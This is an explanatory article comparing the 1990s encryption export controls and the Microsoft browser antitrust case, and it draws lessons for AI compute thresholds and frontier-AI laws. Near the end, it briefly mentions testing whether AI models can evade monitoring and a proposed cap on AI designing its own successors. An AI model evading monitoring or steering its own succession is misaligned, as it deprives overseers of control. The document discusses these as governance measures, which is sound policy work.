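# The Encryption Wars and the Browser Wars: How Governments Handled Two New Information Technologies, and What the Record Says About Governing AI

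## The two disputes and what they were about

The encryption wars, or crypto wars, were a dispute between the United States government and the computer industry over the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles information so that outsiders cannot read it. The dispute peaked in the 1990s, when officials used export licences (government permission to send a product abroad) to slow that spread. The browser wars were a commercial contest in the same decade between Netscape, a young company whose Navigator program brought the World Wide Web to a mass public, and Microsoft, whose Windows software ran most of the world's personal computers. In 1998 the Justice Department sued Microsoft under antitrust law, which protects competition, over its methods against Netscape. Governments now apply both tools to artificial intelligence, through export licences for advanced chips and antitrust action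 over search engines and AI assistants, and people often cite one episode or the other in arguments about AI policy.

### Encryption

To encrypt a message, a computer uses a fixed procedure, or algorithm, to combine it with a secret number called a key. The result is unreadable without the key. The algorithm itself can be public, because a good one relies only on the key for secrecy. An eavesdropper can still try every possible key, so engineers measure strength by key length, the number of bits (binary digits) in the key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1977 the US government adopted a 56-bit cipher, the Data Encryption Standard. Searching for one of its keys takes about 65,000 times as much work as searching for a 40-bit key, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau,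 2005). Key length is a reliable measure of strength only if the algorithm has no flaw that lets an attacker avoid this search.

Until the 1970s, sender and receiver needed the same key, and someone had to carry it from one to the other in secret beforehand. A courier could do this for an embassy but not for a shop with a million customers. If every user may want to talk to every other, *n* users need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, so a thousand users need 499,500. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman proposed in *New Directions in Cryptography* that each user have two matching keys instead. Whatever one key locks, only the other opens. A user lists the enciphering key in a public directory and keeps the deciphering key secret, so a stranger can send that user a private message. The user can also sign a document digitally by transforming it with the secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the public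 one.

Diffie and Hellman had a way for two strangers to agree on a shared key while a third party listens, though they did not yet have a finished two-key system. For example, with small numbers, the two strangers openly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. One picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The other picks 15 and sends 19, calculated the same way. The first then raises 19 to the power 6, and the second raises 8 to the power 15. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 2, which becomes their key. The eavesdropper has seen only 23, 5, 8 and 19. With primes hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper of the time had no practical way to recover the secret numbers. Software typically uses such an exchange only to settle a key, then encrypts the traffic with a conventional cipher. The key lengths that officials and companies fought over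 (40, 56 and 128 bits) are those of the conventional key.

Businesses on the internet badly needed this, because computers can't recognize each other by voice as two people on the telephone can. By 1995 companies wanted to take orders and run bank accounts online, which meant sending card and account numbers over the network. Garfinkel's *Netscape security encryption is cracked*, a newspaper article from that August, described the network's reputation for eavesdropping and hacking. Large firms also had to worry about spies. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, cited a US counterintelligence finding that foreign intelligence services intercepted company faxes through government-owned telephone companies.

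The same protection would hide foreign messages from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications abroad and breaks codes. The National Research Council committee reported that the United States already regularly intercepted messages that no known method could decipher. Weak encryption was also a worry if enough people used it. The committee gave an example in which one message in 1,000 is interesting, intercepting a message costs X and decrypting one costs Y. When most traffic is unencrypted, analysts can find the interesting message and decrypt only that one, for a total of 1,000X + Y. Once everybody encrypts, they must decrypt all 1,000 to find it, which raises the total to 1,000X + 1,000Y. Diffie and Landau add that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. While encryption is rare, its presence is enough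 reason to record a message, but once it is common, the recordings fill the disks. In their judgement, even weak encryption on a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier.

Police forces had a narrower concern. American judges authorised about 1,000 wiretap orders a year, at an average cost of $57,000 each, but investigators relied on seized records far more often than on wiretaps. The committee therefore thought encrypted files were arguably a bigger threat to police work than encrypted calls. In public, officials talked mostly about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, although Diffie and Landau say most American interception targeted other countries, many of them friendly. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with a commercial stake in looser rules. But the committee, which included many former officials and had 13 of its 16 members cleared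 to see classified material, also concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It could not estimate the intelligence loss because senior decision makers disagreed too much about what strategic intelligence was worth to them.

### Operating systems and browsers

An operating system manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. It offers those programs ready-made blocks of code, for jobs such as putting text on the screen, through connection points called application programming interfaces (APIs). A program that relies on the APIs of Windows will not run on Apple's Mac OS until its developer adapts it, which takes time and money. The trial judge in the Microsoft case traced the company's power to this cost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999). Developers wrote first for the system with the most users,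 and buyers chose the system with the most programs, a loop the judge called the applications barrier to entry. Windows had at least 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible machines. It had over 70,000 applications, while the Mac OS had a little over 12,000. IBM had faced the same barrier with its OS/2 Warp system. It spent tens of millions of dollars to attract developers, but the system peaked at about 2,500 applications and a tenth of the market, and IBM stopped trying in 1996.

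A browser is a program that fetches and displays pages from the Web. Navigator, which Netscape released in December 1994, ran on top of an operating system, so nobody had to give up Windows to use it. It also had its own APIs, which made it middleware, software that other programs can run on, whatever the operating system underneath. Netscape had adapted Navigator to more than fifteen operating systems, and in May 1995 it agreed to include the software needed to run Java programs with every copy. Java was Sun's new language, designed to let developers write a program once and run it anywhere. A developer who relied only on Navigator and Java could reach the users of all those systems. If enough developers did so, buyers would have little reason to insist on Windows.

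That same month Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, warned executives in a memorandum entitled "The Internet Tidal Wave" that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system", making operating systems interchangeable. The threat was still distant. The judge counted fewer than 1,000 APIs in Navigator and Java together, against nearly 10,000 in Windows 98, and no middleware could yet support full-featured office programs. The antitrust case therefore concerned a competitor that might have become a serious threat to Windows, and nobody can know whether it would have.

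### The parties, and Netscape's place in both disputes

The State and Commerce Departments shared control of exports. The State Department licensed military goods on its Munitions List, which covered most encryption until 1996, and took advice from the NSA on cryptography. The Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) under the lighter rules of its Commerce Control List. The Justice Department was involved in both disputes. Its staff joined the export-control process during the 1996 reorganisation, and its Antitrust Division and a group of states brought the case against Microsoft.

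The European Commission, which enforces competition law for the European Union, pursued Microsoft separately. Its 2004 decision, which did not concern browsers, required Microsoft to disclose how its server software connects with other programs, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Publishes IT Milestones* (2009). International Business Times' *U.S. antitrust saga for Microsoft expires today* puts the penalty in that case at €497 million. In January 2009 the Commission sent Microsoft formal objections to bundling its own browser with Windows, and in December the company agreed to offer European Windows users a choice of browsers, as DW's *Open Windows* (2009) reported.

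Both American policies applied to Netscape's Navigator browser. Because of the export rules, Netscape offered a 128-bit edition at home and a 40-bit one abroad. In June 1997 the Commerce Department allowed it to export 128-bit software, according to a company announcement that Glenn forwarded to a mailing list (*Netscape, 128-bit export*, 1997). Eleven months later the Justice Department sued Microsoft over its efforts to displace Navigator. Navigator had held more than 70 percent of the browser market in the summer of 1995. AOL later bought Netscape, and the browser faded largely into obscurity, in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department’s landmark judgment against Microsoft will expire* (2011). The key-length limit does not explain Netscape's defeat, since it applied to every American vendor, including Microsoft.

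### Opposite aims

Export officials wanted to hold encryption back, or at least keep its benefits from foreign adversaries, while antitrust enforcers wanted to keep a market open to whatever technology came next. A company breaks American antitrust law by acquiring or keeping monopoly power through conduct that harms competition, not merely by having a monopoly. FindLaw's *Microsoft and the Antitrust Laws in the Digital Age* sums this up as a ban on being both big and bad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the decree that closed the American case was meant to end the illegal practices and "restore the potential for competition" from middleware. The decree, which Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* archive dates to 12 November 2002, therefore did not try to bring Netscape back.

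Delay helped export officials, who wanted to keep good encryption from adversaries for as long as possible, but it could defeat the purpose of antitrust enforcement, since a competitor might fail before the case ended. Even the National Research Council committee, which wanted looser export controls, would have kept some of them to "buy time" while the security agencies adjusted. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit thought three years from complaint to appeal decision was quick for so large a case. The judges were less comfortable that more than six years had passed since the first act in dispute, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

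| Date | Encryption | Browsers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1976 | Public-key cryptography appears in print | | Diffie and Hellman |
| 1977 | The US government adopts the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard | | Diffie and Landau |
| 1992 | Officials agree to quick export approval for certain 40-bit products | | Diffie and Landau |
| 1993 | The government promotes Clipper, a system in which federal agencies hold copies of the keys | | Diffie and Landau |
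| Dec 1994 | | Netscape releases Navigator | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| July 1995 | | Microsoft introduces Internet Explorer | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over most encryption licensing | | Diffie and Landau |
| May 1998 | | The Justice Department and a group of states sue Microsoft | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
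| Sept 1998 | Officials ease exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits | | Diffie and Landau |
| Jan 2000 | New rules largely drop key length as the test | | Diffie and Landau |
| June 2000 | | The trial judge orders a break-up of Microsoft | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| June 2001 | | The appeals court cancels the break-up but upholds the finding of an illegally maintained monopoly | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
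| Nov 2002 | | A court puts Microsoft under a decree of conduct rules | Microsoft |
| Dec 2009 | | Microsoft settles with the European Commission over browser choice | DW |
| May 2011 | | The American decree expires | U.S. Department of Justice |

### Four questions for every instrument

With aims this far apart, no single score can rank a licence against a court order. Four plainer questions apply to both.

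An export licence applied to a product leaving the country, whoever had made it, whereas the Microsoft decree restricted the behaviour of one company.

The two disputes differed in how easily others could copy or replace the technology at issue. Encryption is mathematics and code, so programmers abroad could write their own. In November 1996 SecureScape Technologies, a firm in Jerusalem, offered foreign users of Navigator a test release with the encryption strength that American rules denied them (*Announcing Strong Encryption for International Versions of Netscape*, 1996). The stock of Windows programs was harder to replicate. IBM tried to clone enough of the Windows APIs to run those programs on its own system, but failed despite a massive investment.

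Some of the burden of the encryption export rules fell on people the rules did not name. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and producing a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive. Diffie and Landau conclude that the rules also limited strong encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. An order against Microsoft, by contrast, fell first on the company that had broken the law.

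The executive branch could change export regulations quickly because it didn't need a vote in Congress, and it did so in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Even so, Diffie and Landau call the 1998 change "too little, too late", because buyers had by then come to expect 128-bit encryption. The courts took longer. The decree against Microsoft came seven and a half years after the Gates memorandum, and by then Netscape was no longer an independent company.

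## Export licences and limits on key length

In the early 1990s, whether an American company could sell an encryption product abroad depended first on whether the product was on the Munitions List or the Commerce Control List. The lists rested on separate laws, the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Administration Act respectively, and exporters fared very differently under them. The comparison below comes from the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the study that Congress ordered.

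| | Munitions List (State Department) | Commerce Control List (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | An "inherently military" character, by broad category | Measured performance |
| Government approval before export | Needed | Generally not needed |
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
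| Foreign availability | Officials may ignore it | Officials must consider it |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

### How a licence worked

Encryption that kept messages secret was at first on the US Munitions List, so a company that wanted to export it applied to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. Under the regulations reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a company needed a DSP-5 licence to export technical data and had to supply seven copies of the data. A licence covered a particular foreign recipient and a set of permitted uses, and it could forbid re-exporting the product. The exporter had to write these terms into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them, or face criminal and civil penalties.

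Licensing each sale to a known buyer works tolerably well for a firm that sells a few dozen cipher machines to foreign governments. It works less well for a software publisher, which sells to a wholesaler, who sells to a shop. Diffie and Landau point out that resellers may not know who the final buyers are, or may not want to tell. Approval also took weeks or months, often longer than a business allows for buying even a large system. From 1983 officials issued distribution licences, which let a foreign distributor resell to many customers, and from September 1994 a vendor could act as its own distributor. But the vendor still had to submit the proposed customers, uses and countries in advance, which is impossible for a program that anyone can download.

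A company's better option was to get its product off the Munitions List. It could ask the State Department for a ruling, known as commodity jurisdiction, that the product belonged under the Commerce Department. After a favourable ruling, the government reviewed the product once, and the company could then sell it with far less trouble. The ruling usually covered only object code, the machine-readable form that users find hard to alter. Source code, the version programmers write and edit, generally stayed on the list even when it did the same thing.

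Much of the system was unwritten. The regulations exempted banking products, which could use encryption of any strength. But the licensing staff granted licences for the foreign offices of American companies only by custom, and vendors often could not find out in advance whether a customer counted as American-controlled. The committee heard of a multinational with customer-support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the custom did not easily cover it. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs with no encryption if they had a "socket", a connection point where users could plug in their own encryption, although the regulations did not mention sockets.

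Such uncertainty made suppliers remove more code than they had to. Kerberos mainly checked users' identities, a function the rules exempted, but it also contained a small amount of code for keeping messages secret. To be safe, most sites that distributed Kerberos stripped out all the cryptographic source code, including the part that the identity checks relied on. As far as the committee knew, nobody had asked for a formal decision on a version without the secrecy code.

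### The permitted key length, 1992 to 2000

The 40-bit exception dates from 1992. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of cryptographic software, while *Encryption and U.S. Law* names the parties as the Software Publishers Association and the State Department. Under the exception, mass-market programs that used RSA's RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key went to the Commerce list automatically. Both ciphers work with keys of almost any length, according to the computing publisher O'Reilly, so a company could use the same cipher at home and abroad and change only the key length.

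Key length was one of several conditions. The program had to prevent users from altering the encryption or the way it handled keys. A program with both ciphers was not allowed to encrypt the same data with one and then the other. The public-key exchange that delivered the 40-bit key was limited to 512 bits. To prove compliance, the company encrypted test data with a key, both supplied by the State Department, and sent back the result. If it was correct, the product qualified. Officials published these conditions in a State Department newsletter, so they could change them without asking for public comment.

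The committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit but found none, and thought the number was most likely a political compromise. Many outsiders reasoned that the NSA would allow the export only of products it could easily break, and that anything exportable was therefore too weak to be worth having. The committee observed that this argument, taken to its conclusion, rules out agreement on any key length.

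In November 1996 President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce list. This was nominally a win for exporters, but the order also dropped, for encryption, a rule that had made the list attractive to them. Officials no longer had to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too, and Diffie and Landau recall a general sense that the change would be more in form than in substance.

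In 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain keys. In September 1998, the administration eased 56-bit exports for everyone. It also relaxed the rules on stronger encryption for certain buyers, including insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The rules were starting to depend more on who the customer was than on key length.

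That December the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to leave mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits uncontrolled. Diffie and Landau call this a coup for Washington. Although the agreement relaxed controls on shorter keys, it implied that longer keys would now be controlled in countries that had never restricted them. But such changes take effect only when members write them into their own law, as Koops explains in *Crypto Law Survey*, and European governments were soon relaxing their controls instead. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption export controls among its members and close trading partners.

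By then the United States no longer used encryption strength as its main test. Under the rule of 14 January 2000, officials first asked whether a product was "retail", meaning that it sold widely and in large volume, or was free, with no customisation for each user and little support after the sale. Products meant to protect communications infrastructure did not count as retail. A retail product went through a single review, and the company could ship it if it heard nothing for thirty days. For other products, the buyer mattered most. A sale to a company was often acceptable where a sale to a foreign government was not, though it was unclear how to classify a partly state-owned telephone company. People who put open-source code on the Web only had to notify the Commerce Department.

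Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, write that the policy announced in September 1999 removed virtually all restrictions on retail encryption products. That is fair as to key length, but exporters still had paperwork. The amendments added about a dozen pages to several hundred pages of existing rules, and the government could extend the thirty-day review period if it decided that a review was not going properly. Diffie and Landau still thought the rule a clever compromise, because it kept tighter control over products for protecting national communication systems, the main targets of American intelligence. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) lists two kinds of product that still needed a licence under the relaxed regime: code-breaking tools and programs with an "open cryptographic interface", the sockets at issue in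 the earlier dispute.

### The arithmetic of a key search

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion. The time needed to try them all depends on the speed of the machine. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine of custom chips that tested about 90 billion keys a second.

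| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the key halfway through, so finding a 56-bit key would take between four and five days. The machine could attack only the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, so the other rows are just for comparing key lengths.

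A 40-bit key could be broken without special equipment. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt a message sent to Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode, with an invented name and address. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half the possibilities, or roughly 800,000 keys a second. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched that speed with a single graphics computer, which cost $83,000 and tested 830,000 keys a second. Diffie and Landau write that a personal computer of 1992 could have done the job in a month or so. This looks optimistic, since the personal computer would have needed at least a quarter of the speed of the $83,000 machine.

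The foundation's machine was about 108,000 times as fast as the student's, for about three times the price. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, so in two and a half years the 56-bit key had become roughly as exposed as the 40-bit key had been at the start of 1996. The jump came from designing a chip for one task, which anybody setting a limit by extrapolating from general-purpose computers would have missed. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, ordinary progress would take 24 years to offset the sixteen extra bits.

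| Date | Legal limit for ordinary mass-market exports | Public key search |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Doligez finds a 40-bit key in 8 days |
| Jan 1996 | 40 bits | A student finds a 40-bit key in 8 days with one computer |
| June 1997 | 40 bits, or 56 with a promise of key recovery | Volunteers linked over the internet find a 56-bit key in under five months |
| July 1998 | 40 bits, or 56 with a promise of key recovery | The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine finds a 56-bit key in 56 hours |
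| Sept 1998 | 56 bits | |
| Jan 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine, helped by volunteers, finds a 56-bit key in about 22 hours |
| Jan 2000 | No general limit for retail products, after a review | |

The government freed 56-bit exports two months after a private group had shown that it could find a 56-bit key in less than three days. Each search yields only one key, so the weakness of the permitted products depended on the cost per key. If the group's machine ran without a break for three years, at four to five days a key, it would find about 240 keys, for a hardware cost of around $1,000 each. At the same speed, a 40-bit key would cost less than two cents. A thief would not spend $1,000 to steal a credit card number, but a company with trade secrets would want a key that cost far more to break. An agency that wants to read a whole country's traffic cannot pay $1,000 a message either, so 56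 bits could be too weak for the customer and still too strong for the NSA, and no single key length would satisfy both.

### Netscape's two editions

Netscape's 128-bit domestic edition and its 40-bit export edition had to work together, so a connection between a 128-bit browser and a 40-bit server, or the reverse, used 40-bit encryption. The weakness was plainly artificial, because in the version of Netscape's protocol that Doligez attacked, the export edition built a 128-bit key and then sent 88 of its bits unencrypted. Diffie and Landau observe that strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak encryption, and that when a company sells a better edition at home, foreign customers can see that they are getting less than its best.

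Keeping the strong edition inside the country was easy enough while it was sold in a box, but people could download a file on the internet from anywhere. The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 treated posting strong encryption software online as an export unless the site took precautions. The site had to check that the requesting computer had an address in the United States or Canada, warn the user that the software was under export control, and have the user acknowledge the warning. These checks could stop a casual foreign visitor, but they did little to stop a person who connected through an American computer, or an American who downloaded the file legally and sent it to a friend abroad.

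In June 1997 Netscape obtained permission to export 128-bit software. Microsoft got the same exception, which covered only sales to banks for use in financial transactions, according to O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography*. The companies met this condition by building export browsers that used 128-bit encryption only when the server presented a special digital certificate showing that its owner was an approved institution. Netscape no longer had to know who each user was, because the browser checked the bank instead. This suited a mass-market product much better than a licence that named the customer, and it came after five years of the 40-bit rule.

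### Compute thresholds for AI

Several AI laws also use a number that developers can calculate, training compute, as a stand-in for something officials cannot easily measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter (a learned number inside the model) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. A model that uses 450 billion parameters at a time and trains on 27 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 4.5 × 10¹¹ × 2.7 × 10¹³, or about 7.3 × 10²⁵, operations.

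President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued that same month, used the same threshold to decide which model weights needed an export licence, but the Commerce Department withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model.

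California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first American legislation with a minimum compute threshold, according to the law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the first training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer of such a model must publish a transparency report. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, as National Law Review notes. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

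These laws require much less of developers than the encryption rules required of exporters. A company needed permission to sell a 41-bit product abroad, and could wait months for a refusal. In California, a company can release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if it publishes and reports what the law requires. An error in the threshold therefore does less harm to the firms it covers.

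The opposite error, in which the threshold misses capable models, came to light in December 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that compute has become an insufficient guide to what a model can do, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

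In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure therefore appears to match California's way of counting, and on a plain reading most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold.

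The strongest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. Nesov also guesses that training methods new in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute. If both guesses are right, a developer with those methods could now build a model as good as Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ operations, which would not exceed California's threshold. These are an outsider's estimates, and some have changed. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶, and now suggests a figure close to the worked example above. That figure would still be seven times the European threshold, so the AI Act would cover models that California's law does not.

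### Faster computers and better algorithms

Faster computers gradually undermined the limit on key length. The same 40-bit cipher was easier to break in 1999 than in 1992 because attackers had better machines, and this harmed the buyers of the permitted products. They complained, as did the companies that had to sell those products, and officials could respond by raising the limit a step at a time.

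Faster computers affect a compute threshold differently. They make large training runs cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, and Orrick expects California's law to widen in scope for this reason. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, according to the research group Epoch AI, so the models just under the threshold grow more capable every year. Nobody who builds or buys these models has any reason to complain, so the compute threshold probably will not create a lobby for reform the way the encryption limit did. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, legislators would have to lower it, and a lower threshold would also cover developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

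The limit on key length was also easier to reason about than a limit on training compute. Each extra bit doubles the work of a search, for every sound cipher and every attacker, and the State Department could check a product with one test message. There is no comparable rule for how much danger a tenfold increase in training compute adds. Outsiders also can't tell from a finished model how many operations its training took, so someone has to see the developer's records or monitor the data centre. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a bigger one, makes even an honest count ambiguous, because it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the bigger model's training. Nesov suspects that one of the Opus models was trained with distillation.

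A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks pretraining loss is a clear improvement on compute as a measure because it reflects gains in efficiency. Kaplan replies that reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities without changing its loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models' abilities, including whether they can evade monitoring, with a measure of how much of the research AI is doing. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it would be subject to whichever measure is adopted, but the Sonnet scores are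 a real problem for Pachocki's proposal.

The rule of January 2000 solved a similar problem by basing controls on the product and the customer. Some American legislators are trying a version of this for AI. A Michigan bill uses spending instead of compute, and applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including $5 million or more on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. In November 2026 California's state government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California also has a timetable for revising its threshold, which the Munitions List never had. The state's Department of Technology must tell the legislature by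 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether the definition of a frontier model needs updating (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

Switching measures would be harder for an international agreement. Many proposals for one depend on inspectors who watch the largest computing clusters, and backslashN fears that clusters too small to attract inspection may soon be enough for a dangerous model. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody knows. Leading companies have still spent heavily when their training runs were small. According to You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. A test based on a company's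 total spending would easily cover Anthropic, even in a year when every model it released stayed under 10²⁶.

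## Government access to keys as the price of export

The limit on key length kept the encryption in exported products weak enough for the NSA to break, but it also left buyers exposed to anyone else with a fast computer. Diffie and Landau presume that officials saw the limit as an interim measure. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which it hoped would be a lasting arrangement. The chip would give the public strong encryption for telephone calls, while the government kept a copy of every chip's key, a practice known as key escrow.

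### From a warrant to readable speech

The NSA chose the chip's cipher, Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key. It kept the design secret, so manufacturers could obtain Skipjack only inside a finished chip. At the start of a call, two Clipper telephones agreed on a new session key and encrypted the conversation with it. Each chip also sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with a key unique to that chip. The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" shared by every Clipper chip.

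Investigators with a court order would record the call and open the block with the family key, which gave them the chip's serial number. They would send that number, with proof of their authority, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and to the Treasury Department. Each agency held half of the chip's own key, and investigators needed both halves to unlock the session key, which then unlocked the recording. The same chip key would open every other call they had recorded from that telephone, so only rules and procedures confined them to the calls a judge had approved.

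### The argument over Clipper

Officials presented Clipper as better protection than people could otherwise buy. Because outsiders could not inspect its cipher, Skipjack, the government let a small panel of experts review it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, led the panel and wanted to address the suspicion that the NSA had classified the cipher to hide a flaw. According to Kehl and colleagues, the panel found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. It estimated that in 36 years, searching for a Skipjack key would cost what searching for a Data Encryption Standard key cost then. That estimate is consistent with Skipjack's key being 24 bits longer, if the cost of computing halves every eighteen months. Denning became one of Clipper's most vocal defenders, arguing that escrow balanced personal privacy against the good of society.

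In a 1994 Wired article, Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief counsel, addressed why a criminal would buy such a telephone. He argued that encryption caused the police little trouble as long as criminals had to buy special equipment and hand it out to their associates. He worried that if every cheap telephone had an encryption button that worked with all the others, even careless criminals would be safe from wiretaps. On this view, Clipper could work without fooling anyone, but it had to become the ordinary choice, and the government promised to buy enough Clipper devices to push the market that way.

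NIST received 320 comments on the plan, and two were positive. Diffie objected that public-key cryptography had freed people from trusting a third party with their keys, and that escrow would restore that dependence. Companies disliked that the chip was expensive and had a single supplier, and many critics suspected that a ban on other encryption would follow. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would use the one code whose keys the government held when many others were on sale.

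Leahy and Baker may both have been right, since they had different criminals in mind. But Baker's argument held only if Clipper became the standard in practice. The government adopted it as a federal standard in February 1994, and the next month 80 percent of Americans in a CNN/Time poll opposed it. Later that year Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could defeat the access feature. Diffie and Landau write that the standard "found few takers".

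### Key recovery and the export bargain

The administration then dropped the chip but still sought access to keys. Under "software key escrow", companies would build access into their own programs, using any cipher with a key of up to 64 bits, and private agents certified by the government would hold the keys. In return, the government would relax export controls on those products. Officials revised the offer in 1995 and 1996, and critics called the new versions Clipper II and Clipper III. The name also changed, to "key recovery". The same bargain allowed firms that promised to develop key recovery to export 56-bit products in 1997 and 1998.

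Export rules gave officials leverage they lacked at home. According to Diffie and Landau, nobody made a serious effort to get Congress to regulate the domestic use of encryption. A company that sold one product worldwide would also put the recovery feature into its American edition. Senator Conrad Burns introduced a bill to prohibit mandatory key escrow, and in May 1996 he called the administration's third attempt "a swing and a miss".

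In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, convened by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, examined the government's demands. The government wanted access to both stored files and live communications, without the user's knowledge, within about two hours of a request at any time of day. It also wanted nearly everyone, including people in other countries, to use the system. Companies had some reason to keep spare keys to their own files, in case an employee died or left, but little use for spare keys to live communications, since a person who loses a message in transit can ask for it again.

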